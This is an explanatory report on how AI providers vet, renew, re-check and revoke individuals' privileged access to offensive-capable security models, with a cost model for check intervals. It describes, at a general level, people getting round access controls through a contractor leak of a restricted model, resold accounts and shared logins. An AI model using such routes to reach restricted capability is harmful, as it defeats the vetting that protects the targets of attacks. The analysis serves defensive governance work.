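# Renewing, Re-checking and Revoking Individuals' Access to Offensive-Capable AI

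## Who holds privileged access to offensive AI, and how they get it

Several AI companies now let vetted security professionals use AI models for work that they do not allow ordinary users to do with them, including exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points). Privileged access means permission to use a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets, or a more capable model that the public cannot use. The provider is the company that runs the model and gives this permission, and its scheme for vetting applicants is a trusted-access programme. The holder is the person who can use the access, whether the provider approved that person by name or approved an employer. The grant is the recorded permission, not the password, key or session that the holder uses to exercise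 it.

A grant of access depends on facts about a person: who they are, whom they work for, what their job is and whether they are reliable. Providers establish some of these facts when someone applies. Identity proofing shows that a person is who they say they are, usually by matching an official document to a live photograph. Vetting is the further judgement that this person or organisation should have access. For some facts, a provider accepts an attestation, a signed statement by the applicant or employer that the provider does not itself check. Any of these facts can change within a week of approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published accounts of how people get access, which leaves open what happens to it afterwards.

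### One capability, two uses

The surest way for a security team to find out whether a flaw can be exploited is to build a working exploit and run it against a copy of the system. An attacker could use the same exploit to break into the real one. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one case, the model chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Linux's maintainers received a report and fixed the flaws.

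The two uses differ in whether the user has permission, which a model cannot determine from the text of a request. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for corporate customers, suggests that customers confirm their access works by asking the model to write and document an exploit for one publicly catalogued flaw. With the access on, the model may produce a demonstration confined to the user's own machine. In OpenAI's example of a refusal, the model declines the same request but offers to build a tool that checks for the flaw and to write notes on fixing it.

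Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* concedes that it is hard to make safeguards both strong and precise enough for a field with helpful and destructive uses. Providers therefore vary the safeguards by user. One way is to put different safeguards around a single model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and any gap in their test scores comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The other way is to train a separate model for security work and keep it from the public, as OpenAI has done with its Cyber models.

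Researchers use the term differential access for the general policy in which a developer shapes who can use a dangerous capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They argue that two simpler policies fail. If a company locks its model away, attackers can wait for openly published models to catch up, steal a model or build their own, and defenders will be unprepared. If the company releases everything, anyone with a subscription gets the model's help. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that full closure makes the defensive benefit depend on one vendor's private decisions about whom to serve, and places verified, monitored access between the two extremes. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that access should become narrower and more conditional as systems become more capable and autonomous. They also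 explain that the policy needs a hosted model, because a provider that runs the model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Once the provider has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can do neither for downloaded copies.

Selective access has drawbacks. Vetting takes time and staff, and the schools, hospitals and water utilities that most need help are often badly placed to prove they should have it. Selective access also gives a few companies power over the whole cybersecurity industry, a shift that Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described in June. And the argument for it assumes that the people who have access are the people the provider meant to admit, which is easiest to ensure on the day of approval.

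### The tiers of Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program

OpenAI began the older of the two best-documented programmes on 5 February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It grew to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now runs it as Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced its two tiers, Blue and Red.

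Anthropic started by giving Mythos Preview to organisations it had picked. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic accepts applications through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which went from a single level of access to three tiers on 6 October 2026. Anthropic said it would move existing Glasswing members into the highest tier.

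| Tier | Who may apply | Work the tier is for |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, companies, governments | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Business and enterprise organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, confirming that reported flaws are real |
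| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, development of exploits and offensive tools |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |

In both programmes, a person applying alone can reach only the lowest tier. OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals hold Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for that exception.

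### Getting into Daybreak

Individual applicants for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, live where OpenAI offers the programme and have an eligible paid plan. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter sign-in setting, and register at least one physical security key, a small device used to confirm that they are the one signing in. OpenAI says applicants can start identity verification only after their plan and account meet these conditions. It then weighs the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

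Companies instead apply through an intake form, which an administrator must approve and submit. Persona, an identity-verification firm, emails the contact named on the form to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, and OpenAI then reviews eligibility and suitability. For Red, the company must also enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through the company's own system.

Once OpenAI has vetted and approved a company, the company chooses which of its staff get access. Every Daybreak control is off by default, and a workspace owner has to turn it on for particular users or groups. For software that calls the models directly, an owner of the company's account has to turn it on for a particular project. Staff who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT account must then also turn it on themselves before making a request.

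The effect of a Blue grant depends on the model. Blue holders get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have relaxed safeguards only for Red holders. Every Red organisation can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that this model will complete requests that standard models may refuse, including exploit development. The later GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red. By default, OpenAI also accepts direct software requests to that model only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance.

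Some prohibitions apply in both tiers. OpenAI forbids compromising a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it treats dual-use work as abuse when the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. Holders may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell the access or use it to power a product for customers, although OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate partner programme that lets approved firms use the models in security products and client work. The models still refuse some requests even under Red.

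### Getting into the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic asks individuals applying for Defense Access to provide a physical government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a serious security programme. A current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old is enough. The company must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show competence through certificates, published work or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a testing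 accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without such a credential instead needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic wants evidence that it can check at the source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to finish these reviews within two weeks, but heavy demand has made them take longer.

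Specialized Access is for teams that test power grids, flight operating systems, interbank transfers and similar systems. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The applicant must show authority to test such systems and say which activities the Red Team tier still blocks.

Other conditions rest on the applicant's word. For the upper two tiers, an organisation attests that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices under its own control, restricts outbound network traffic, and carries out background checks. Anthropic does not list the results of those checks among the evidence it asks for. This arrangement is reasonable, since an employer can learn things about its staff that a software vendor cannot, but it makes the vetting of individuals depend on how well the employer does it.

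In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay on. An approval covers work on the organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. Work for clients needs a second approval, and serving customers without one is grounds for removal. Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, for 30 days by default with the Mythos models, though some organisations are exempt.

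### Google's programme and the government's lists

Google runs a comparable scheme for organisations. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot for governments and trusted partners in July. The full launch followed on 2 September, when *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant organisation, covering its security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and must track which employees have access and how they use it. Google states this tracking duty more plainly than OpenAI or Anthropic does in describing entry to their programmes.

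Access to offensive-capable AI has at times depended on US government decisions that the provider did not control. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI was restricting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. On the same day, the administration let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after the Commerce Department had in effect banned it. OpenAI called its restriction temporary and now offers GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards to users without government approval. The White House's "trusted partner" programme for early access has been harder to follow, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

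### Three kinds of holder

In the simplest case, a provider approves one individual, such as an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains open-source software. The provider has examined that person's identity document, and the grant covers nobody else. The holder may have no employer, in which case only they can tell the provider that something has changed.

Employees covered by an organisation's approval deal less directly with the provider than people approved individually. Anthropic lets administrators add people without a new application. In the upper tiers, the number of additions is limited, and the people added must belong to the team named in the original application. On its Team plan, which is for smaller organisations, every user gets Defense Access automatically. Employees who get access in these ways may never have shown the provider an identity document. The employer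 knows who has access and why, but the provider learns of a resignation or transfer only if the employer reports it or it is evident from the account. One person can also have both a personal Blue approval and a place in an employer's approved workspace, each granted on the basis of different facts.

The remaining privileged users are staff of AI laboratories and outside evaluators. They get access through a job or a testing agreement and may see a model in a rawer state than any customer does. Anthropic publishes cybersecurity scores for Claude Opus 5.5 "without safeguards", so someone must have run it that way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest, evaluators send prompts, read the answers and receive minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they get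 partial access to its internals and substantial information. At the highest, they can examine its internals and receive comprehensive information. Toh and Jain treat auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) as a class that cuts across their tiers, because both groups need structured access to mid-level and frontier systems.

### After approval

In June, *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) argued that a vendor's decision to admit a business does not make that business ready for cyber AI. The same gap exists for individuals. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI can end an individual's approval when the account's security settings lapse. Providers can detect both from their own systems, but those systems don't show when someone changes jobs, is dismissed or falls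 into debt.

A provider can respond to such changes in four ways. Renewal is a decision, due on a fixed date, about whether to continue a grant of access. Re-verification means rechecking a fact the grant depends on, at any time and for any reason. Revocation ends a grant, and suspension pauses it while someone settles a question. All four are already used outside AI, and providers can learn from two older practices.

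Companies manage their staff's access through a practice called joiner-mover-leaver. Employees receive access when they are hired, exchange it for different access when they change roles, and lose it when they leave. Updates to personnel records trigger these changes, so the method works only as well as the link between the personnel department and the systems that hold the permissions.

Governments need to re-check people who hold security clearances, which let a person see secret material after a background investigation. Traditionally, they repeat the investigation after a fixed number of years, a practice called periodic reinvestigation. The United States has been moving to continuous vetting, in which automated record checks raise an alert when they turn up something relevant, such as an arrest.

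Both practices exist partly because of insiders, people who misuse access that an organisation properly gave them or that they kept after it should have ended. Examples include a trusted engineer who turns against an employer and a former employee whose account nobody closed. Stricter entry checks do little about either, since both were entitled to the access when they received it.

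## What an approval certifies and how it goes out of date

Anthropic's approval emails in September, before its programme had tiers, were brief. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) tells an applicant that Anthropic has relaxed its safeguards for one organisation's account, to allow the security work the applicant described. The email gives the organisation's ID number but does not list the people who will use the account, their jobs or the systems they may test.

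The approval makes sense only if six things are true of the person using the AI. They are who the provider or employer thinks they are, they control the account, they work for the stated organisation, their job needs the capability, they have permission to test the systems concerned, and they are reliable. Any one of these can become false while the other five stay true.

| Claim | What makes it false | Who learns first | What could detect it |
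|---|---|---|---|
| This is the named person | A forged, stolen or borrowed document at the start | The impostor; the state, if the owner reports a theft | New identity proofing with a live photograph |
| That person controls the account | Theft, lending or sale of the sign-in | The holder, if they lent it; sometimes the provider, if someone stole it | A fresh sign-in with a physical key; a new live photograph; monitoring for unusual use |
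| They work for the stated organisation | Resignation, dismissal, the end of a contract | Holder and employer | A link to the employer's personnel records |
| Their job needs the capability | A transfer, a promotion, the end of a project | The employer, usually the line manager | A manager's review of who has access; long disuse |
| They may test these systems | The client's contract ends or the owner withdraws permission | The system's owner and the tester's employer | A dated permission, confirmed with the owner |
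| They are reliable | Debt, a grievance, coercion, a crime | The holder, then colleagues or the police | Background and record checks; monitoring |

The provider is rarely the first to know, except perhaps when a thief takes over an account.

Identity is the most durable of the six. The result of a sound check should hold for years, but if an impostor fooled the check, the claim was never true, and repeating the same check may give the same wrong answer. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges do not count as proof. This is reasonable for establishing identity, but it means the check produces no evidence about where someone works.

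Control of an account can change in minutes. OpenAI requires individual holders to have a physical security key. The sign-in secret on it can't be copied to another device, so a thief needs the key itself. Software often signs in with an API key instead, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. When someone signs in to Codex with an API key, their access depends on the project that the key belongs to. Anthropic limits the damage from a stolen API key by making Defense Access customers replace their keys at least every seven days, and on 15 December it will stop accepting API keys in that tier.

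Employment and need both depend on the employer's decisions, but one can change without the other. Someone who moves from the testing team to sales may no longer need access, but still works for the stated organisation and keeps the same email address and sign-in.

Permission to test applies to a specific person, system and date. A tester may have permission to attack a bank's website this week but not its payment system. OpenAI requires Daybreak users to have this permission, but only the system's owner can grant it, not the AI provider.

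A judgment that someone is reliable is a prediction about how they will behave, and no document proves it. A clean background check shows that the checker found no recorded problem by a certain date.

### Authentication, identity proofing, authorisation and vetting

People often use "verified" to cover identity proofing (who someone is), vetting (whether to trust them) and two further processes. Authentication confirms that whoever is signing in has the password, key or device that belongs to the account. Authorisation, in the computing sense, means looking up what a signed-in account may do, and the grant is the record that the system consults. (Security professionals also use the word for a system owner's permission to test, which is a separate matter.)

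Success at one of the four does not establish any of the others. Under OpenAI's rules for individuals, an applicant who registers a security key and proves their identity is not guaranteed approval. OpenAI can also suspend a holder's access if their account security no longer meets the rules, even though the holder remains identity-verified. At companies, by contrast, an employee can have full authorisation without OpenAI having verified their identity individually.

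The distinction matters most when a provider re-checks someone. A dismissed employee who repeats the selfie will pass, because they are still the same person. A fresh sign-in will also succeed if the employer has not closed the account. Both checks work properly, but neither tests whether the person still works there. OpenAI does sometimes use one check to make up for a lapse in another. Individuals who lose access over their account security must prove their identity again to regain it, which is sensible because someone else could have taken over the account while its protection was weak.

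In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI says it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. Monitoring may happen to reveal that someone has changed jobs or attacked a system without permission. Otherwise, OpenAI relies on unchecked attestations for those facts.

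### Three hard cases

Suppose a penetration tester works for a firm whose contract with a hospital ended yesterday. The tester has the same account, employer and job, and is as reliable as before, but no longer has permission to test the hospital's systems. If the tester runs yesterday's exploit again this morning, perhaps to see whether the hospital has fixed the flaw, the model receives the same request, but the test is now an unauthorised attack.

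The hospital and the testing firm know that the contract has ended, but the provider probably doesn't. Anthropic requires a second approval for client work, which covers each service a firm offers, not each client. For a service run by the firm's own staff, Anthropic asks how the service works, who operates the model, what customers receive, who the security contact is and which company officer signs off. It does not ask for client names or contract dates.

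The end of one client's contract is not a reason to revoke a tester's grant, since the tester may have other clients. The client's permission to test needs its own end date, in a system that the tester's firm controls. The firm could require testers to select a current contract before starting a session, and block targets that the contract doesn't cover. A provider could ask for the same information, but it would then hold a list of which organisations were being tested and when, and clients might reasonably object to that.

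In a second case, a foreign company buys a security researcher's employer, and the researcher keeps doing the same work. The claim about employment is still true, but different people now ultimately direct the employer, and the authority behind any permission to test the company's own systems has changed too. The researcher is as trustworthy as before, but the new owner may be able to pressure them.

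Routine checks could easily miss a change of ownership, because the legal name, address and registration number that Anthropic collects can all stay the same when a buyer acquires a company's shares. Senior managers know about the sale months ahead, and a government that reviews foreign takeovers may know too, but the researcher might read about it in the news on the same day as the provider. To detect the change, a provider would have to check ownership records or ask the customer. It would then need to vet the organisation again, because it approved the company under different control. Some purchases should make no difference to the approval, but one by a company based where the provider does not offer its programme plainly should.

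The third case is a holder who lends an account to a colleague. The colleague may be on the same team, have the same training and be working on the same authorised test, but the approval's claim that the named person controls the account is now false. OpenAI forbids customers to share individual logins between users, both in the customer terms that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April (OpenAI, 2026) and in its general services agreement.

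A physical security key makes it harder for an approved user to lend an account to someone far away, but the user can still easily hand the key to a colleague in the same office. A second sign-in will not reveal the loan if the colleague also has the key. A new live photograph would, and signs that the account is active in two places might. The loan matters even if the colleague is honest, because the usage records attribute the colleague's activity to the approved user. When the colleague leaves, the employer will find no access in the colleague's name to remove.

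Seat limits may encourage login sharing. Anthropic allows up to 75 people in its Red Team tier and 25 in its Specialized tier. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces in the Console, Anthropic's control panel for software customers, lose access, so a team with more people than seats has a reason to share a login.

Some people sell their access. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes research by Okta Threat Intelligence, part of an identity-management company, into a grey market for AI accounts. Sellers exploit sign-up bonuses and start-up credits, then resell model access at a steep discount. One service relays its customers' requests through a pool of accounts and charges 5–15% of the official price. A seller who relays requests can also read them. Okta's researchers thought it highly probable that users in China were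 using such services to get around regional restrictions.

These were ordinary accounts with no privileged access, but the findings show that people the providers exclude will pay to get in, and that strangers may be using an account in good standing. Anthropic has responded by asking some new users to prove their identity. This should make it harder to open accounts in bulk, but it cannot stop a verified person from selling their access.

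### The Mythos Preview incident

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, without approval. Citing documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, it said they had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, two weeks earlier. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

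Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that someone then employed at a contractor working with Anthropic appeared to have helped the group. Anthropic did not confirm that person's role in its statement.

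If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor's employee may have satisfied several of the six claims. They could have been a real, correctly identified person, using their own account and working for the company they named. The failure was in reliability, or in the match between the access and the job. None of the claims held for the other members of the forum, because no provider or employer had considered those people.

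The incident is weak evidence for checking people more often. The group got in on launch day, before any approval could go out of date, and a yearly renewal would have come far too late. The incident is better evidence that trust passes along a chain of organisations, and that a provider may see little of what happens further down the chain. The group used the model regularly for two weeks before Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic's statement refers to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests but does not prove that the company learned of it from the journalists.

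In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software-security company Contrast Security, said of the leak, "It was bound to happen." He estimated that thousands of people across the 40 or so approved companies probably had access. His figure is a guess, but he is right that every extra person adds some risk. However, the leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own contractors rather than a customer, so even a demanding application form for customers would not have covered that person.

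### Delegated vetting

Providers mostly use delegated vetting, which means they approve an organisation and rely on it to vet its staff and choose who gets access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes how Anthropic issues a grant to the organisation, where an administrator attaches it to a workspace (a separate area within the company's account) and adds the users. Only an owner or administrator should submit the organisation's application, and Anthropic tells other staff not to apply separately. A company with a full Red Team allocation could therefore have 75 people using the access after only one of them has shown Anthropic an identity document.

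Delegation has advantages. An employer knows its staff better than a provider can, and it can add a new colleague to an urgent investigation without waiting for an outside company. Employees also don't have to give their passports to every software supplier their employer uses. A provider would be slower if it vetted thousands of security staff itself.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the provider gets good information about computers but poor information about people. Anthropic can check automatically whether a workspace meets the programme's technical requirements, and the workspace stays inactive until it does. Anthropic can also count the users, but only the administrator knows whether a new user really belongs to the approved testing team. Anthropic's programme guide also doesn't specify what the attested background checks must cover or how recent they must be. A company that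 investigates employment history and criminal records every few years could therefore sign the same statement as one that made a single phone call to a referee a decade ago.

Delegation also depends heavily on the administrator, who can grant access to a friend or forget to remove a former colleague. A large company can have a second person review those decisions. At a small testing firm, the administrator, the manager and the most active user may be the same person, who would then be supervising their own access.

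Longer chains make this worse, and some programmes have rules that shorten them. If an organisation relies on outside testers, Anthropic says the testing firm should apply itself. OpenAI lets contractors use its government version of the programme, but only for the approved government work. Both rules keep the user close to an organisation the provider has examined. The Mythos Preview report suggests providers should apply the same principle to their own suppliers.

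### The duty to report changes

A provider can require customers to report changes it cannot see. OpenAI does this in its Participant Addendum, which sets extra contract terms for companies. The English text appears in OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian page for applicants that still uses the programme's older name, Trusted Access for Cyber. The applicant company promises that everything on its application form is true and that it will tell OpenAI of any material changes for as long as it uses the access. False information on the form is a material breach of contract. So is failing to tell OpenAI in writing that any answer has changed or is no longer complete, which, read literally, covers even trivial changes.

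The company is also responsible for everything done through its approved credentials, and must report suspected misuse immediately. It may give access only to its own personnel with a valid need, and may not share the credentials with third parties. If a use that breaks the addendum harms a third party, the company must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, without the usual cap on its liability. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to cover these costs are exempt from that requirement. OpenAI can also suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

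The duty to report changes covers only the answers on the form. The form's headings concern the organisation, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use of the models. A new corporate parent might well change one of those answers, but if a tester who is not the main contact is arrested or moves to another department, the answers would probably stay the same.

A provider could instead have certain events trigger the duty. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which applies to business partners, not the cyber programme, requires partners to report immediately any government investigation or formal allegation involving the partner or its personnel. Such a clause would cover the arrested tester if the employer knew about the arrest.

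An employer has an incentive not to report a takeover. Reporting invites a new review and perhaps a suspension in the middle of a project, while silence has no consequences unless the provider finds out or something goes wrong. A purely self-interested company would weigh the certain inconvenience of reporting against the expected penalty for silence. The penalty could be very large, since liability is uncapped, but the chance of facing it is small for a quiet change that harms nobody. OpenAI's programme pages give no figures for how often customers report changes, so how well the duty works in practice is unknown.

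The addendum makes a company liable for every use of its credentials, which gives it more reason to promptly remove someone who has left than to report the departure to OpenAI. For most staff changes, removal is enough. The provider needs to hear about changes that the employer cannot fix itself or would rather not mention: a new owner, a new purpose for the access, or an employee dismissed for misusing it who may apply again elsewhere.

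Even a willing employer can fail to report. The person who signs the OpenAI form promises to send written notice if they learn that an answer is wrong. But that person may work in security, while the lawyers know about the takeover and the personnel department knows about the dismissal. A few years later, the signatory may have left, and nobody else may remember the promise. A smaller obstacle is that Anthropic does not let applicants edit an application after submitting it.

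Providers could make reporting easier by naming the events that matter and promising that routine ones will not interrupt access. They could also ask employers directly whether anything has changed. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* allows for this by requiring applicants to be willing to supply further information both before and after they get access. An employer that doesn't mention a new owner might have overlooked it, but one that answers "no change" when asked has made a false statement.

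## Renewal: access that ends unless it is justified again

A provider that asks employers whether anything has changed must also decide what happens if nobody answers. Under expiry by default, every grant has an end date, and access stops on that date unless someone rechecks the facts and renews it. Without an end date, access continues until someone finds a reason to stop it. The choice matters most for holders nobody is thinking about, such as a tester whose manager has left or a small firm whose contact address no longer works.

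### The case for expiry by default

The case for ending access unless it is justified again rests on three premises, each open to reasonable objection: the facts that supported granting access change, nobody reliably reports those changes, and access should not continue just because nobody has said anything.

Testers move to other jobs, clients end contracts and companies change owners, but most facts about most holders stay the same from one year to the next. If one holder in ten stops qualifying each year, about nine in ten yearly renewals will end in the same decision as before, and each will take everyone involved some time. That is a good reason to keep renewals short and not too frequent, and to leave out durable facts such as identity. It is a weaker reason to grant access with no end date, because the provider cannot tell in advance which holders will stop qualifying.

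Employers don't report departures reliably because they have little to gain from it, and the person who promised to report may not hear that someone has left. A provider could try to fix the reporting instead of making everyone reapply. If an employer's personnel system automatically sent the provider a notice of each departure, a yearly form would add little. But an independent researcher has no personnel department, and automatic links break. The provider may not notice, because a broken link looks the same as a year in which nobody left. An end date limits how long someone who has left can keep access because of such a failure.

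Failure to answer a renewal notice is poor evidence that a holder has become untrustworthy. A hospital's security team might miss the notice because it is busy fighting an attack, and would then lose access when it most needed it, while a careful impostor would reply the same day. The better argument for letting access lapse is that someone who wrongly loses it will complain, so the provider will learn of the mistake, whereas someone who wrongly keeps it has no reason to say anything. The provider can also limit wrongful lapses by sending several reminders, writing to a second contact and allowing a short extension during a live incident. A holder whose access lapses can still use the ordinary model.

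These replies are more convincing for the upper tiers, where a holder can do more damage and usually belongs to an organisation with staff to handle the paperwork. For a volunteer with the lowest level of access, a burdensome renewal could easily do more harm than good.

### How long the interval should be

A simple model shows how to balance the cost of checking against the harm of checking too rarely. It uses four quantities:

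- c is the cost of one check, including the holder's time as well as the provider's.
- λ (lambda) is the rate of disqualifying changes per holder per year.
- h is the expected harm for each year that a disqualified person keeps access.
- T is the number of years between checks.

Checking every T years costs c/T a year. A disqualifying change can happen at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, or T/2. Multiplying that by the rate of changes and the yearly harm gives λhT/2. The total yearly cost per holder is therefore:

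c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of checking and increases the harm. To find the lowest total, take the derivative with respect to T and set it to zero: −c/T² + λh/2 = 0. Rearranging gives:

T = √(2c/λh)

At this interval, the provider spends exactly as much on checking as it loses through late discovery.

Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a check costs $200, one holder in ten stops qualifying each year (λ = 0.1) and wrongly continued access does $5,000 of expected harm a year, for example through a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 million incident. The best interval between checks is then √(400/500), or 0.89 years, which is about 11 months. If the harm is ten times larger, the best interval shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2, to 3.4 months, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm.

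| Illustrative case | Best interval | Yearly cost per holder |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of $5,000 a year; every check catches every change | 10.7 months | $447 |
| Harm of $50,000 a year; every check catches every change | 3.4 months | $1,414 |
| Harm of $5,000 a year; each check catches a change half the time | 6.2 months | $775 |
| Harm of $5,000 a year; checks always miss the same half of changes | 15.2 months | $316, plus the harm from changes that no check finds |

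The provider only needs to get the interval roughly right. In the $5,000 case, checking yearly costs $450 a year in total, only $3 more than the best possible interval. Checking twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total by a quarter. But larger errors are expensive, and a five-year interval would cost $1,290 a year.

The last two rows of the table both describe a check that catches only half of changes, yet they lead to opposite advice. In one, the misses are random, so each check has a 50% chance of catching any given change. A change waits half an interval on average for its first check. Half of all changes survive that check, a quarter survive the next, and so on, which adds an average of one more interval. Wrong access then lasts for 1.5 intervals instead of 0.5, so the provider should check more often and be willing to pay for a better check. A $600 check that caught everything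 would give the same yearly total as a $200 check that caught half.

In the other row, the check misses the same changes every time. A renewal form with no question about ownership, for instance, will not reveal a takeover however often the company fills it in. The check can detect only the remaining half of changes, so the provider should check less often and use the resources this frees for a different kind of check. Without one, a holder would have about a 22% chance, after five years, of having gone through a change that no renewal would find. A provider should therefore find out why its checks fail before it shortens the interval.

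The formula also suggests checking different facts at different intervals. If checking employment through an automatic link costs $1 and the other inputs stay the same, the best interval is about 23 days. An interview or a new background check costs far more, so it should happen less often. A single yearly renewal that covers everything will probably check employment too rarely and identity too often.

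The model assumes that harm builds up evenly over time, which is plainly wrong in some cases. A dismissed employee could attack a former employer the same evening, and the forum members who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview did so on launch day. No practical renewal interval is short enough for such cases. Handling them requires a check when an event such as a dismissal happens, or better control over who gets access at the start.

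### Renewal periods in other fields

The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people whose jobs give them access to nuclear weapons, certain nuclear materials and related facilities. The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires them to requalify at least every 12 months through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment and a management evaluation that includes drug and alcohol testing. According to the department's *WHAT IS THE HRP?*, the supervisor considers any information, including security concerns, that bears on whether the person can do the work reliably and safely.

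A psychologist also interviews each member, and new candidates take a psychological test as well (rules reproduced on FindLaw). Employers must give the doctor and the psychologist an analysis of the job's tasks before either may assess the person. Under the 2012 Code of Federal Regulations, a security specialist reads the person's security file after receiving the other results.

This renewal examines the person closely and costs much more than a form. That makes sense when a mistake could involve a nuclear weapon, but AI providers could not reasonably give every penetration tester a medical examination. The rule about job tasks would transfer more easily, since a reviewer has to know what someone does now to judge whether they still need exploit development.

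US rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins allow longer gaps. An individual's approval and the laboratory's own registration each last at most three years, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The limit for individuals was previously five years, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2005). To approve someone, the government relies on a security risk assessment by the Attorney General, which looks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal record. The assessment does not include a yearly interview or a supervisor's opinion.

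Three years seems oddly long compared with the one-year limit for nuclear work. With a $200 check and λ = 0.1, it would be the best interval only if wrongly continued access to pathogens did about $444 of expected harm a year, which is implausibly low. The interval is probably longer because the government does not rely on renewal alone. It can revoke an approval at any time if a law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of certain terrorism-related crimes, and the laboratory must immediately report when someone's access ends. In the formula, λ should count only the changes that would otherwise go unnoticed until renewal. If other reports promptly caught nine changes in ten, λ would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the best interval in the $5,000 case would rise from 11 months to almost three years.

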